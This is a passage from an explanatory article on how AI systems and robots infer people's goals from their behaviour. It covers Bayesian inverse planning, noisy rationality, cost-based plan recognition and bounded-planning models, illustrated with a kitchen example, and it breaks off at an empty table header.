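# Inferring people's intentions from their behaviour so that an AI system can act safely around them

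## What it means to infer an intention, and how it bears on safety

Intention inference is the task of working out from a person's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. People do this routinely, as when a driver sees someone at the kerb glance over a shoulder and eases off the accelerator. Engineers want machines to do it too, because robot arms on assembly lines, driverless cars and software assistants all act among people with their own goals, and a machine with no estimate of those goals will sometimes get in the way. Researchers also call the task intention recognition, goal recognition or plan recognition, and they use the names loosely. *IntentVLM* (2026), a paper on recognising intentions in video, treats intention, goal and plan as so closely related that similar methods often work for all three.

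Suppose a woman is standing in the doorway of a kitchen, with the kettle to her left, the sink straight ahead and the fridge to her right. A robot has to cross the room to take a basket of washing to the machine next door. The woman has not spoken to the robot, and may not have noticed it, when she takes a step.

### Movement, goal, plan, intention, preference

A camera can measure the length and direction of a person's step, but these measurements don't show why the person took it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action gives the example that a person moving her head may be agreeing with someone or shaking off an insect.

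A goal is a state of the world that a person is trying to bring about. Suppose the woman's goal is to have a cup of tea in her hand. A plan is a way of reaching that goal, such as filling the kettle, boiling it, finding a mug and adding milk. One goal allows several plans (she might fetch the milk first, which would send her right instead of left), and a single step can fit plans for different goals. An intention is a goal she is committed to, together with a plan for reaching it. A preference, such as liking tea better than coffee, outlasts all of these and holds even while she is asleep.

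The idea that commitment is what makes an intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory treats intentions as parts of plans (Bratman, 1987). On his account, even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not commit her to doing anything (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Intention"). The woman may want tea more than anything else in the room and still be undecided about whether she has time. Once she has decided to have it, she will tend to stick with that decision without reconsidering it, and she will start to think about how to get it.

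People don't reconsider their plans at every step, so an estimate of what she intends now is probably still useful a few seconds later. But Bratman also holds that plans are typically partial and people fill them in as they go. She may not have decided about the milk yet. If so, a system that predicts with high confidence that she is going to the fridge next would be attributing to her an intention she hasn't formed.

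Engineers usually use these words more loosely. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023), a review of recent work on robots that share tasks with people, calls the notion of intention "complicated and ill defined". In the studies it covers, the word can mean an overall strategy (we take equal turns), the next step of a job (attach the red leg to the table) or a location (put the tool in the top-left corner). In the kitchen example, "the kettle" is a spatial goal, short for the state in which the woman is standing at the kettle.

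The same review separates intention inference from motion prediction, which forecasts where a body or a hand will be next without necessarily explaining why. It acknowledges that the boundary is blurry, and some systems do both. Predicting that a person will be half a metre further left in a second is enough to prevent a collision in that second. "She is going to the kettle" is a claim about her goal. If it is right, it also helps predict what she will do over the next couple of minutes, and therefore whether the robot can safely put its basket down in front of the kettle.

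### States, policies and what a state is worth to someone

To compute with these ideas, researchers usually describe the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) sets out its parts. A state describes how things stand at one moment, such as where the woman and the robot are and whether the kettle is full. An action is something an agent can do in a state, and the model gives the probability of each state that might follow. A reward is a number attached to each such change of state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every state, or a probability for each possible action.

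The value of a state, under a given policy, is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at future steps, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. When the rewards and the policy are a person's, V(s) is the value of the state to that person, or roughly how well placed she is to get what she wants.

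An example with invented numbers shows why this is useful. Suppose reaching her goal is worth 10 points to the woman, each step subtracts 1 point, and there is no discounting. If she wants the kettle, which is three steps away, her present state is worth 10 − 3 = 7. If the robot then stops on the left-hand side of the room, she has to walk round it, which takes six steps and lowers the value of her state to 4. But if she wants the fridge, three steps away on the right, her state is still worth 7 after the robot stops on the left. The robot's effect on her therefore depends entirely on her goal, which no sensor can measure directly.

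At best, the robot can assign a probability to each goal the person might have. The prior is the probability it gives each goal before it has seen her do anything. In a household of tea drinkers at seven in the morning, the kettle might well start with a higher probability than the fridge. The posterior is the probability after the robot has seen her behaviour. If she steps to the left, the kettle becomes more probable and the fridge less, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. Hoffman and colleagues see it as an advantage of this approach that a person can inspect every assumption in it, but note that the answer depends heavily on the prior and on the modeller's other choices.

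### How a machine with its own task gets in the way

If a robot's job is to do the washing, anything else it changes along the way is a side effect. The textbook section *Social Impact* defines a side effect as something unintended that happens as a consequence of an agent's action. It gives the example of a delivery robot, which should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants outdoors.

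In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list side effects as one of five research problems about AI accidents. They imagine a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path and the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else that a robot could damage.

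Amodei and colleagues explain that a robot penalised for any difference between the room now and the room at the start does better by resisting every change, including changes other people make. In the kitchen, such a robot would score higher if the woman never boiled the kettle. A better penalty compares what happens with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, so the woman's own actions no longer count against the robot. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. They also point out that a robot carrying a heavy box is not being passive if it suddenly stops. In a narrow kitchen, a robot that stands still may be in the woman's way.

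"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, since "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Ideally, a system would understand the other agents around it, including humans, and act without damaging their interests. The paper considered practical systems with a rich enough model of people to do this in general still a long way off.

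Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues took up this suggestion. They gave a simulated agent extra reward according to how good a state it left behind for others. In one of their illustrations, a worker takes a tool from the shed and keeps it for the whole shift, long after finishing with it, while others who need it wait. An agent whose reward includes their interests has a reason to take the tool back. The experimenters supply the agent's initial probability distribution over what the others value, which is reasonable in a small simulated world. In a real kitchen, the agent would have to get that distribution another way, most obviously by watching the woman. This is the main link between inferring intentions and safety, because methods for staying out of people's way require at least a rough idea of what those people are trying to do.

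Driverless cars provide a real-world example of this harm. In July 2026 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, publicly called for action over a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, the agency's letter to the industry described cars that drove into active emergency scenes and cars that "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters". A new California rule will penalise robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

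These cases are good evidence of the harm, but weaker evidence that inferring intentions would prevent it. According to the letter, the cars failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones, so at least part of the problem was perception, which a better model of what firefighters want would not have fixed. Still, a car could detect an ambulance and then pull over into the one gap the crew was about to use.

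### Following instructions and learning values

An instruction is a message that someone directs at the machine. Hoffman and colleagues describe a factory worker who places car parts for a robot to weld. The robot could wait for a command, wait until the parts are in position, or reason about which stage of the assembly the worker has reached and be ready in advance. Only the last option requires inferring an intention. Following an instruction and inferring an intention overlap when a person steers a robot arm through a clumsy control, because the machine has to guess the goal behind an imperfect command, although the person still means that command for the robot.

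The woman in the kitchen is a bystander, someone the robot's actions affect but who is not the user it is there to help. Her step is weaker evidence of her intention than a sentence would be, because she did not take it to communicate anything. She has not asked for help either, so if the robot's estimate is right, the proper response may be just to leave the left side of the room clear.

Learning a person's values is a larger task than inferring her intention, because it covers what she cares about across many situations and over a long time, rather than what she is trying to do now. Hoffman and colleagues exclude preference learning from their survey, although they acknowledge that it clearly involves some intention inference. Evidence about a person's values can help a system infer her intentions, and vice versa, but neither determines the other. If she is known to like tea, for instance,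 she is more likely to be reaching for the kettle. But someone can also conclude that she ought to quit smoking and decide to continue, an example philosophers use against the view that intending something is the same as judging it best. A system that predicted her actions from her considered values would be wrong each time she smoked, and one that inferred her values directly from her actions would conclude that she is happy as a smoker.

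To cross a kitchen safely around someone, a robot probably needs to know only her immediate goal. A system that managed her money for a year would need to know much more about her. In both cases, knowing what someone is trying to do doesn't settle whether a machine should help, because the goal may be harmful, as a burglar's is.

### Where the idea came from

Psychologists were studying how people read purpose into movement before AI was a field of research. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which three cardboard shapes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to watch it and write down what happened. All but one described living beings, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. They told a second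 group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons, and 33 of that group explained that the disc went into the "house" out of fear or to get away from the fight.

The experiment shows how little information people need to infer a goal, and how much they agree when they do. It can't show whether they infer goals accurately, because the cardboard figures had no intentions and so no answer was correct. Heider and Simmel stated that correctness was not their concern. When they ran the film backwards for a third group, all but two of the 44 viewers still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

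Early AI researchers called the task of inferring intentions "plan recognition". Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented a system called BELIEVER as a psychological theory of how observers understand another person's actions by inferring the actor's goal and arranging the actions into a plan. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of planning and said that nearly all the work so far had been limited to particular domains, such as understanding stories or running a helpful computer interface. Programs of that period typically matched observed actions against a plan library, which is a list of known plans.

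*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) recounts how, from about 2009, researchers found a way to do without the library. They used a planning program to work out good ways of reaching each goal, and counted a goal as more likely when the observed actions fitted one of them. This reasoning, which looks for the goal that would have made the actions sensible, is the core of what cognitive scientists call inverse planning.

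Machine learning reached a similar idea in a different way. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a lot of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Researchers have used it to infer both passing goals and lasting preferences, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse. Amodei and colleagues pointed to a cooperative version, in which a machine and a person work together towards the person's goals, as one possible approach to side effects.

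The robot carrying the washing first has to estimate, from what it can see of the woman, how likely she is to go to the kettle, the sink or the fridge. Its builders then have to test such estimates against what people actually did next, a test that is impossible with cardboard triangles. Only then does it make sense for the robot to use the estimates to decide whether to cross in front of her, go round behind her or wait.

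## Computing how likely each goal is from a person's actions

If the woman in the kitchen doorway steps to the left, she could still be taking a slightly crooked route to the sink, or be about to turn round and go to the fridge. But the step would be more surprising under some goals than others. Inverse planning calculates how surprising it would be under each goal, then uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each goal.

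### Bayes' rule for goals

For a single action, the rule is

P(g | a, s) = P(a | s, g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | s, g′) × P(g′)

where g is a goal, s is the state before the action and a is the action. P(g) is the prior and P(g | a, s) is the posterior. The remaining term, P(a | s, g), is the likelihood: the probability that a person with goal g would take action a in state s. The sum runs over all the candidate goals (here a designer has simply listed three) and makes the posteriors add up to 1. If the step were equally likely under every goal, the posteriors would equal the priors and the robot would have learned nothing.

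The likelihood is the hard part to calculate. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) derives it from the general principle that people tend to take efficient routes to their goals. A program that can plan a route to the kettle can then work out how someone who wanted the kettle would probably move, even in a room where nobody has collected any data. A designer who instead filmed thousands of people crossing kitchens and counted their steps would have to start again for a kitchen with the fridge on the other side.

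### Noisy rationality

People don't always take the most efficient route, so the model makes efficient actions more probable without making them certain:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a for goal g, meaning the total reward a person with that goal can expect if she takes the action now and acts sensibly afterwards. The sum runs over all the actions open to her. The model assumes noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The rationality parameter β sets how much more likely she is to choose better actions over worse ones.

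As before, the woman loses one point for every step, so Q drops by 1 for each step that an action adds to her shortest route. Adding the same amount to every Q leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only these extra steps matter. Suppose the numbers of extra steps are as follows.

| Her move | If she wants the kettle | If she wants the sink | If she wants the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 2 |
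| Straight on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With β = 1, if she wants the kettle, the three moves have weights exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. These add up to 1.50, so the probability that she steps left is 1/1.50 ≈ 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.37/1.74 ≈ 0.21 if she wants the sink and 0.14/1.50 ≈ 0.09 if she wants the fridge. With equal priors, the posteriors are these three likelihoods divided by their total, which gives 0.69 for the kettle, 0.22 for the sink and 0.09 for the fridge.

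If she steps left again, the posteriors from the first step become the priors for the second. The kettle rises to 0.89, while the sink falls to 0.09 and the fridge to 0.02. (This keeps the same extra costs for both steps. In a real room they would change as she moved.)

These figures depend heavily on β. At β = 0, every move is equally likely whatever she wants, so the robot learns nothing from watching her. At β = 0.3, one step to the left gives the three goals probabilities of only 0.45, 0.31 and 0.25, but at β = 3 the same step gives the kettle 0.95. A robot instructed to keep clear of any goal above 50 per cent would therefore stay away from the kettle at β = 3 but could block it at β = 0.3.

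A designer can't look up the right β. In one experiment by Baker and colleagues, β = 2.0 brought the model's inferences closest to those of human observers watching dots in a maze, but that value doesn't measure how people walk around kitchens. β also depends on the units of cost. If each step cost half a point instead of one, β would have to double to give the same probabilities. In practice, many researchers hold it constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's choices between outputs, describes noisy rationality as the standard model of human decisions and β as a parameter that standard approaches hold constant.

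The prior matters too, especially early on. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 for the kettle and 0.2 for each of the others, because this household drinks a lot of tea. One step to the left then raises the kettle to 0.87, nearly as high as two steps did from equal priors. If she steps right instead, the fridge rises to only 0.58, compared with 0.69 from equal priors.

The robot can use the same quantities to predict her next move, which it needs to do to avoid bumping into her. Baker and colleagues average the likelihood of each future action over the posterior. After one step left (with β = 1 and equal priors), the woman's next move is left with probability 0.51, straight on with 0.32 and right with 0.17. The probability that she wants the kettle is 0.69, but the probability that her next step takes her towards it is only 0.51, because even someone who wants the kettle doesn't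 always walk straight there.

### How well this describes people

To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the end of the wall, viewers gave a lower probability to a goal that it could have reached faster through the gap. Inverse planning also lowers that goal's probability, because going round the wall is a detour only if the dot is heading there.

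The version of the model that best matched the viewers' judgements allowed the goal to change along the way. This makes a large difference when someone turns round. Suppose the woman takes two steps left and then one step right. If the robot assumes that her goal is fixed, it can explain the last step only as noise, and the kettle still has a probability of 0.73 and the fridge only 0.10. If it instead assumes a one-in-four chance before each new step that she picks afresh from the three goals, the fridge moves narrowly ahead, by 0.41 to 0.38. A robot that assumed a fixed goal would therefore still be keeping out of the way of the kettle while she walked to the fridge.

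The formula can also predict poorly when several of the available actions are similar. It comes from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for choices between separate options, but Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that movements aren't separate options. They asked people to choose a route round an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw the same left-hand route and three similar ones on the right. Because the formula counts each route separately, it predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did.

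In the kitchen, the way the designer lists the options can change the robot's conclusions. If the designer lists three slightly different ways of stepping right, each with the same extra cost as before, the probability of the kettle after a single step to the left is 0.75 instead of 0.69, even though nothing about the woman has changed. Bobu and colleagues propose giving less weight to options that resemble many others. Their model predicted 47.5 per cent for the second group, which was statistically compatible with what people did, although with only 37 people in that group this is not a demanding test.

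A more serious difficulty is that people's mistakes often aren't random. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks at most four steps ahead on a grid with two rewards. She goes to the nearer reward because it is the only one she can see. A program that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the further one can't be much better, since otherwise she would have gone there. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person's irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

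Adjusting β helps only up to a point. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared fitting β to each simulated person with assuming β = 1. Fitting β was important when the simulated people were noisily rational and still somewhat useful when they had systematic biases, but no value of β could always reproduce those biases accurately. This makes sense because changing β raises or lowers the probability of all suboptimal actions together, whereas a short-sighted person repeatedly makes one particular kind of mistake.

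### Comparing two plans for each goal

So far the calculation has needed Q for every action, in every state, for every goal. This takes little computation for walking across a room, since there might be a few hundred positions and a computer can work out all the shortest routes in advance. Each update then takes a few multiplications. But suppose the robot has to infer whether the woman is making tea, coffee or soup. The state must then include whether the kettle is full, whether the milk is out, which cupboards are open and so on. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 30 of them give about a billion.

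Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, avoid computing all this. They use a planner, which is a program that takes a starting state, a list of actions with their costs and a goal, and searches for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For each candidate goal G, they run the planner twice:

1. Find the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions O in the order they occurred. Call its cost c(G, O).
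2. Find the cheapest plan for G that does not include them all in that order. Call its cost c(G, not O).

The difference between the costs, Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O), measures how far out of her way the person has gone if G is her goal. A formula of the same exponential kind turns it into a likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as before. If Δ is large and positive, someone pursuing G would have had a much more efficient alternative, so the observations count against G. If Δ is negative, avoiding the observed actions would have been less efficient, so they count in favour of G.

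If the woman wants the kettle, the best alternative to her first step to the left would take one more step, so Δ = −1. For the sink, Δ = 1, and for the fridge, Δ = 2. With β = 1 and equal priors, the posteriors are 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. These differ slightly from the earlier 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09 because this method compares the step with only the best alternative, not all of them.

Ramírez and Geffner get an ordinary planner to include or avoid particular actions, without modifying the planner, by adding a marker to the planning problem for each observed action. Each marker switches on when its action happens after all the earlier observed ones. Requiring the plan to end with the last marker on gives the first cost, and requiring it to end with that marker off gives the second. The observations can have gaps, so the method still works if the robot didn't see the woman fill the kettle.

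Their main illustration is a walk on an 11-by-11 grid. A walker starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for one of six goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. The walker reaches E by an indirect route that no shortest path to any of the six goals would follow. An earlier method of theirs accepted a goal only if the observations fitted an optimal plan, so it would have ruled out all six. The probabilistic version updates its estimate as the walk goes on. Up to step 3 the most likely goals are A, B and C, after step 7 they are D and C, and after step 11 only E is left.

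After step 6, for example, the route to A that includes the observed path has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, while the shortest route that avoids that path has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. The difference is about 3.2 for A but only 0.8 for C. If β is 1 and the priors are equal, C is about seven and a half times as likely as A.

### How much of the plan the observer needs to see

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on several tasks. In the block-words task, someone stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 possible words, and the program has to identify the word from a sample of the actions. The table compares a planner that always finds an optimal plan with a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds. Each row shows averages over 15 problems.

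| Share of actions seen | Cheapest plan: true word ranked top | Words tied for top | First plan found: true word ranked top | Words tied for top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 6 | 0% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 100% | 3.25 | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.23 | 54% | 1.23 |
| 70% | 100% | 1.27 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.13 | 73% | 1.07 |

The accuracy figures only make sense alongside the columns of ties. A score of 100 per cent with a tenth of the actions visible means that the true word was always among six that the method couldn't tell apart. That is still useful, since the plans average only 10 to 12 actions and a tenth of one is about a single action. The greedy planner produced far fewer ties but was much less accurate. It sometimes found a plan with a higher cost than necessary, which distorted the cost difference.

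The optimal planner was more accurate than the greedy one, but it took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem, compared with about 53 seconds. A compromise, which kept improving its plans for up to four minutes, was as accurate as the optimal planner except when only a tenth of the actions were visible. These times were measured on 2010 hardware, but the method still requires solving two planning problems for every candidate goal, and an observer watching live has to solve them all again after each new action.

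The test was also easier than real life in two ways. In block words, Ramírez and Geffner drew the observed actions from optimal plans, so they included no mistakes. The actions could come from anywhere in the plan, including the end, whereas a robot watching the woman sees only the first tenth of what she does, and many plans begin the same way.

The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the person and the observer know the starting state completely. It considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. If four plans reach a goal at the same lowest cost and the observed actions fit just one of them, the method gives those actions a probability of 50%, although 25% would be more sensible. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and argue that the approximation is reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones.

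### Making it faster

An observer can avoid much of this computation when people are moving around a known space. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) replaces the cost of the best route that avoids the observed points with the cost of the best route overall, which the observer can calculate once, before the person moves. The paper proves that the two versions agree except when every optimal route to the goal passes through the observed points.

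The woman's step to the left is such an exception, because every shortest route to the kettle starts with it. The simpler formula gives the kettle a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.65, because it doesn't distinguish a goal that requires the step from one that merely permits it. But the ranking of the goals stays the same. Masters and Sardina show that it can change only if the observations also fit an optimal route to some other goal.

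They also found that the ranking depends only on where the person started and where she is now. A robot could therefore calculate a map of the kitchen in advance, showing the most likely goal for someone at each position, and then look up the answer. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* (2018), a shorter version of the same work, reports that the simpler formula ran up to twelve times faster in tests on standard maps. The lookup method always picked the same most likely goal as the full calculation, or one tied with it, but its probabilities were usually different. That difference could matter for a robot that weighs risks instead of simply assuming the most likely goal.

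Another shortcut uses landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a goal must take. Boiling water is a landmark for making tea, but getting the milk out isn't, because the person may drink it black. The program finds each goal's landmarks in advance and scores the goal by the fraction of them it has observed. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) ran this method as a baseline on a blocks task with about 20 goals. The method took two to three seconds per problem. The true goal was among its top choices 44 per cent of the time with a tenth of the actions visible, 63 per cent with half of them and 100 per cent with all of them, and it rarely had more than one top choice. But a fraction of landmarks isn't a probability, so a robot that needs a confidence estimate would have to calculate it another way.

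Scores like these may be too optimistic. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, note that planning programs generated the behaviour in the standard test sets, usually with one plan per goal. They produced five different plans for each goal and ran the landmark method on all of them. With a tenth of the actions visible, 57 per cent of its picks were right if it had to recognise the goal from at least one of the five plans, but only 13 per cent if it had to do so from all five. With half the actions visible, the figures were 90 and 54 per cent, and the gap nearly closed only when every action was visible (95 and 93 per cent). A robot will usually have to decide before then to get out of a person's way in time.

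### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Suppose the woman picks up a mug in one hand and the teapot in the other, walks to the fridge and finds she can't open it. Under noisy rationality, this is a series of poor actions, each with its own small random error. A more natural explanation is that she made a reasonable plan that didn't extend to opening the fridge.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, build this explanation into the model. Their simulated person searches through possible future states for a plan until she reaches a limit, which averages 38 states in their main tests. She then carries out the partial plan that looked most promising, and plans again when it runs out or when something unexpected happens. Both the limit and the search vary at random, so the noise is in her planning, and she follows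 whatever plan she has exactly.

An observer can't see these partial plans, and there are too many to enumerate. The method, called sequential inverse plan search, therefore keeps a sample of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It works like this:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses from the prior. The main tests used ten for each goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, extend any partial plan that has run out, by running the limited search again.
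3. Give more weight to hypotheses that fit the observation and less to those that don't.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, drop the weak ones and copy the strong ones.
5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its posterior probability.

A further optional step restores dropped goals that later start to look likely. It is needed to correct the worst mistakes, but it is hard to tune and slows the method down.

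The second step saves computation because the observer never has to work out a complete plan for every goal. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, says in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do."

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a maze that contains three coloured gems, some locked doors and keys that work only once. In one example, the player wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. She walks past two keys that she needs and uses her only key on the first door, so she can no longer reach the gem. Their method still infers that she wanted it, because a short-sighted planner would head straight for it in this way. A version of Ramírez and Geffner's method fails here because it assumes that a plan to the goal always exists, and once the key is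 gone it gives all three gems the same probability. The ordinary noisy-rationality method wrongly infers that she wanted the red gem.

This matters for safety because a machine could help a person whose plan has just failed, or at least avoid hindering her further. If the machine takes the failure as evidence that she never wanted the outcome, it will misjudge her goal when she could most use its help.

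For a broader comparison, the researchers used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which here means the method from the start of this section, where a noisily rational policy is computed for every goal in advance and Bayes' rule is then applied. The table gives each method's average computing time per action and the share of problems in which it ranked the true goal first, measured halfway through the person's actions.

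| Task | Candidate goals | Plan search: correct | Earlier method: correct | Plan search: seconds | Earlier method: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 56% | 42% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | 84% | 49% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Network intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

MIT CSAIL summarised these results as 75 per cent accuracy at 20 to 150 times the speed. That is fair for the three larger tasks, but in the taxi task, which has only 125 states, the earlier method was faster. It was also much more accurate by three-quarters of the way through (92 per cent against 67). When a problem is small enough to solve completely in advance, doing so is probably best.

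The 33 and 5 per cent in the table are no better than guessing, but they are little evidence of whether noisy rationality describes people well, because the earlier method hadn't finished computing its policies after 250,000 rounds. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the unfair advantage of knowing in advance which states people would visit, it got 100 per cent on the intrusion task at the halfway point. Their adaptation of Ramírez and Geffner's method was usually the most accurate, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation per action as plan search. So the main reasons to prefer plan search are its speed and how it handles mistakes.

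In a small pilot study, participants watched ten recordings of the gem maze and judged the player's goal as each one played. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of plan search and 0.51 with those of the noisy-rationality method. The difference came mainly from backtracking. When a player turned round to fetch a key, people's judgments and plan search's estimates both changed quickly, while the noisy-rationality method treated the move as noise for some time. In a separate test, five people did the tasks themselves, and three-quarters of the way through, plan search identified their goals in 79 per cent of gem mazes and 73 per cent of block-words problems. Five people is too few to settle much, but it is encouraging that the method worked on plans made by people.

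*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives better evidence that people plan as they go. It analysed 95 people playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. Some of the puzzles were impossible, and players took about 15 steps on average before realising this, which suggests that most of them hadn't planned all their moves before they started. When the same people had to infer another player's goal, a Bayesian model with a plan-as-you-go planner fitted their answers well.

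That study also used the time people take to act, which all the methods above ignore. Players spent about 2.8 seconds on a key move when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard, so a long pause suggests that the person has a difficult goal. Observers took pauses into account, mostly when the actions themselves were uninformative. If the woman stops in the doorway for five seconds, she probably has a harder goal than getting a glass of water from the sink.

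Plan search also makes demanding assumptions. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference* (2020), the reviewers' main concerns were that the method assumes actions have predictable effects and that it knows how the person plans. The paper's own tests partly support the second concern. Accuracy in block words fell to 43 per cent when simulated people judged their distance from the goal much more crudely than the method assumed. But most of that loss came from how erratic such people are, since telling the method about the cruder rule didn't help. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a later version that combines the two ideas in this section by modelling a person who searches only a limited way ahead and then chooses among actions with β-controlled noise.

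Speed remains the practical obstacle. A person crossing a kitchen takes a step roughly every half second, and even the quickest plan-search result in the table took longer than that per action. Newer hardware helps, but real settings have far more possible goals and states than these puzzles. *MindZero* (2026) describes exact Bayesian inference as potentially intractable in real-world domains. It instead trains a language model to produce likely goals and their probabilities directly, without planning at the time of use.

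Whichever method the robot uses, it divides all the probability among the goals on its list. If the list contains only the kettle, the sink and the fridge, their probabilities will add up to 1 even if the woman has come into the kitchen to look for her glasses.

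## Choosing which goals to consider

A well-chosen list of goals is less likely to omit a person's true goal, though noticing an omission is a separate problem. Listing every possible goal isn't a good solution, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals and each extra goal leaves less prior probability for the others. The designer also has to decide what sort of thing a goal is, since "the kettle", "a cup of tea" and "breakfast" could all describe what the woman wants.

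### How far ahead and how finely

How far ahead the robot has to look depends on its task. It must look a few seconds ahead to avoid a collision, but several minutes ahead to leave its basket on the worktop. Most existing systems look only a short way ahead. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) notes that machines that share control with a user typically estimate what the user wants at that moment, while robots in a shared workspace predict their partner's next step. Longer-range goals are harder to infer because many of them begin with the same actions.

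A woman filling a kettle might be making tea, coffee or soup. Suppose a robot gives each of these goals a probability of 0.3 and all other goals together 0.1. If the robot is instructed to stay out of the way of any goal with a probability above 0.5, none qualifies. It could then block the kettle, even though the chance that she needs it is at least 0.9. A coarser list of goals would avoid this, as would adding up the probabilities of all the goals that need the same object.

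Goals also differ in how close a person has to get to them. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, gave goals in a simulated maze a reward that fades with distance:

reward = ρ × (1 − d/δ), or zero if that is negative

Here d is the distance to the goal, ρ is the reward for reaching it and δ sets how far the goal's appeal extends. A drinking fountain is useful only to someone standing next to it, whereas people can enjoy a flower from several places. Ullman and colleagues averaged over three values of δ, so that a goal could be a single point, an area about the size of a room or the whole maze. Someone who comes into the kitchen to talk to a friend at the sink may stop two metres short of it. If every goal on the list is a point, the robot can explain that stop only as noise.

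### Changes of mind and stops on the way

Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street when she pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to one place, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be heading to her next goal. Their maze experiments compared a model for each explanation. The first assumes a fixed goal, the second a goal that can change at any step, and the third a final goal with a possible subgoal on the way. They also tested a simple rule that infers the goal only from the direction of the person's latest movement, which is the second model with the chance of a change set to 1.

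In the first experiment, 16 people judged the dot's goal in 36 maze conditions, which differed in the position of one goal, whether the wall was solid or had a gap, and the dot's path. Stopping the animations at different points gave 99 clips. In the second, another 16 people saw the whole path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched a dot make up to four complete journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

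| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Latest movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
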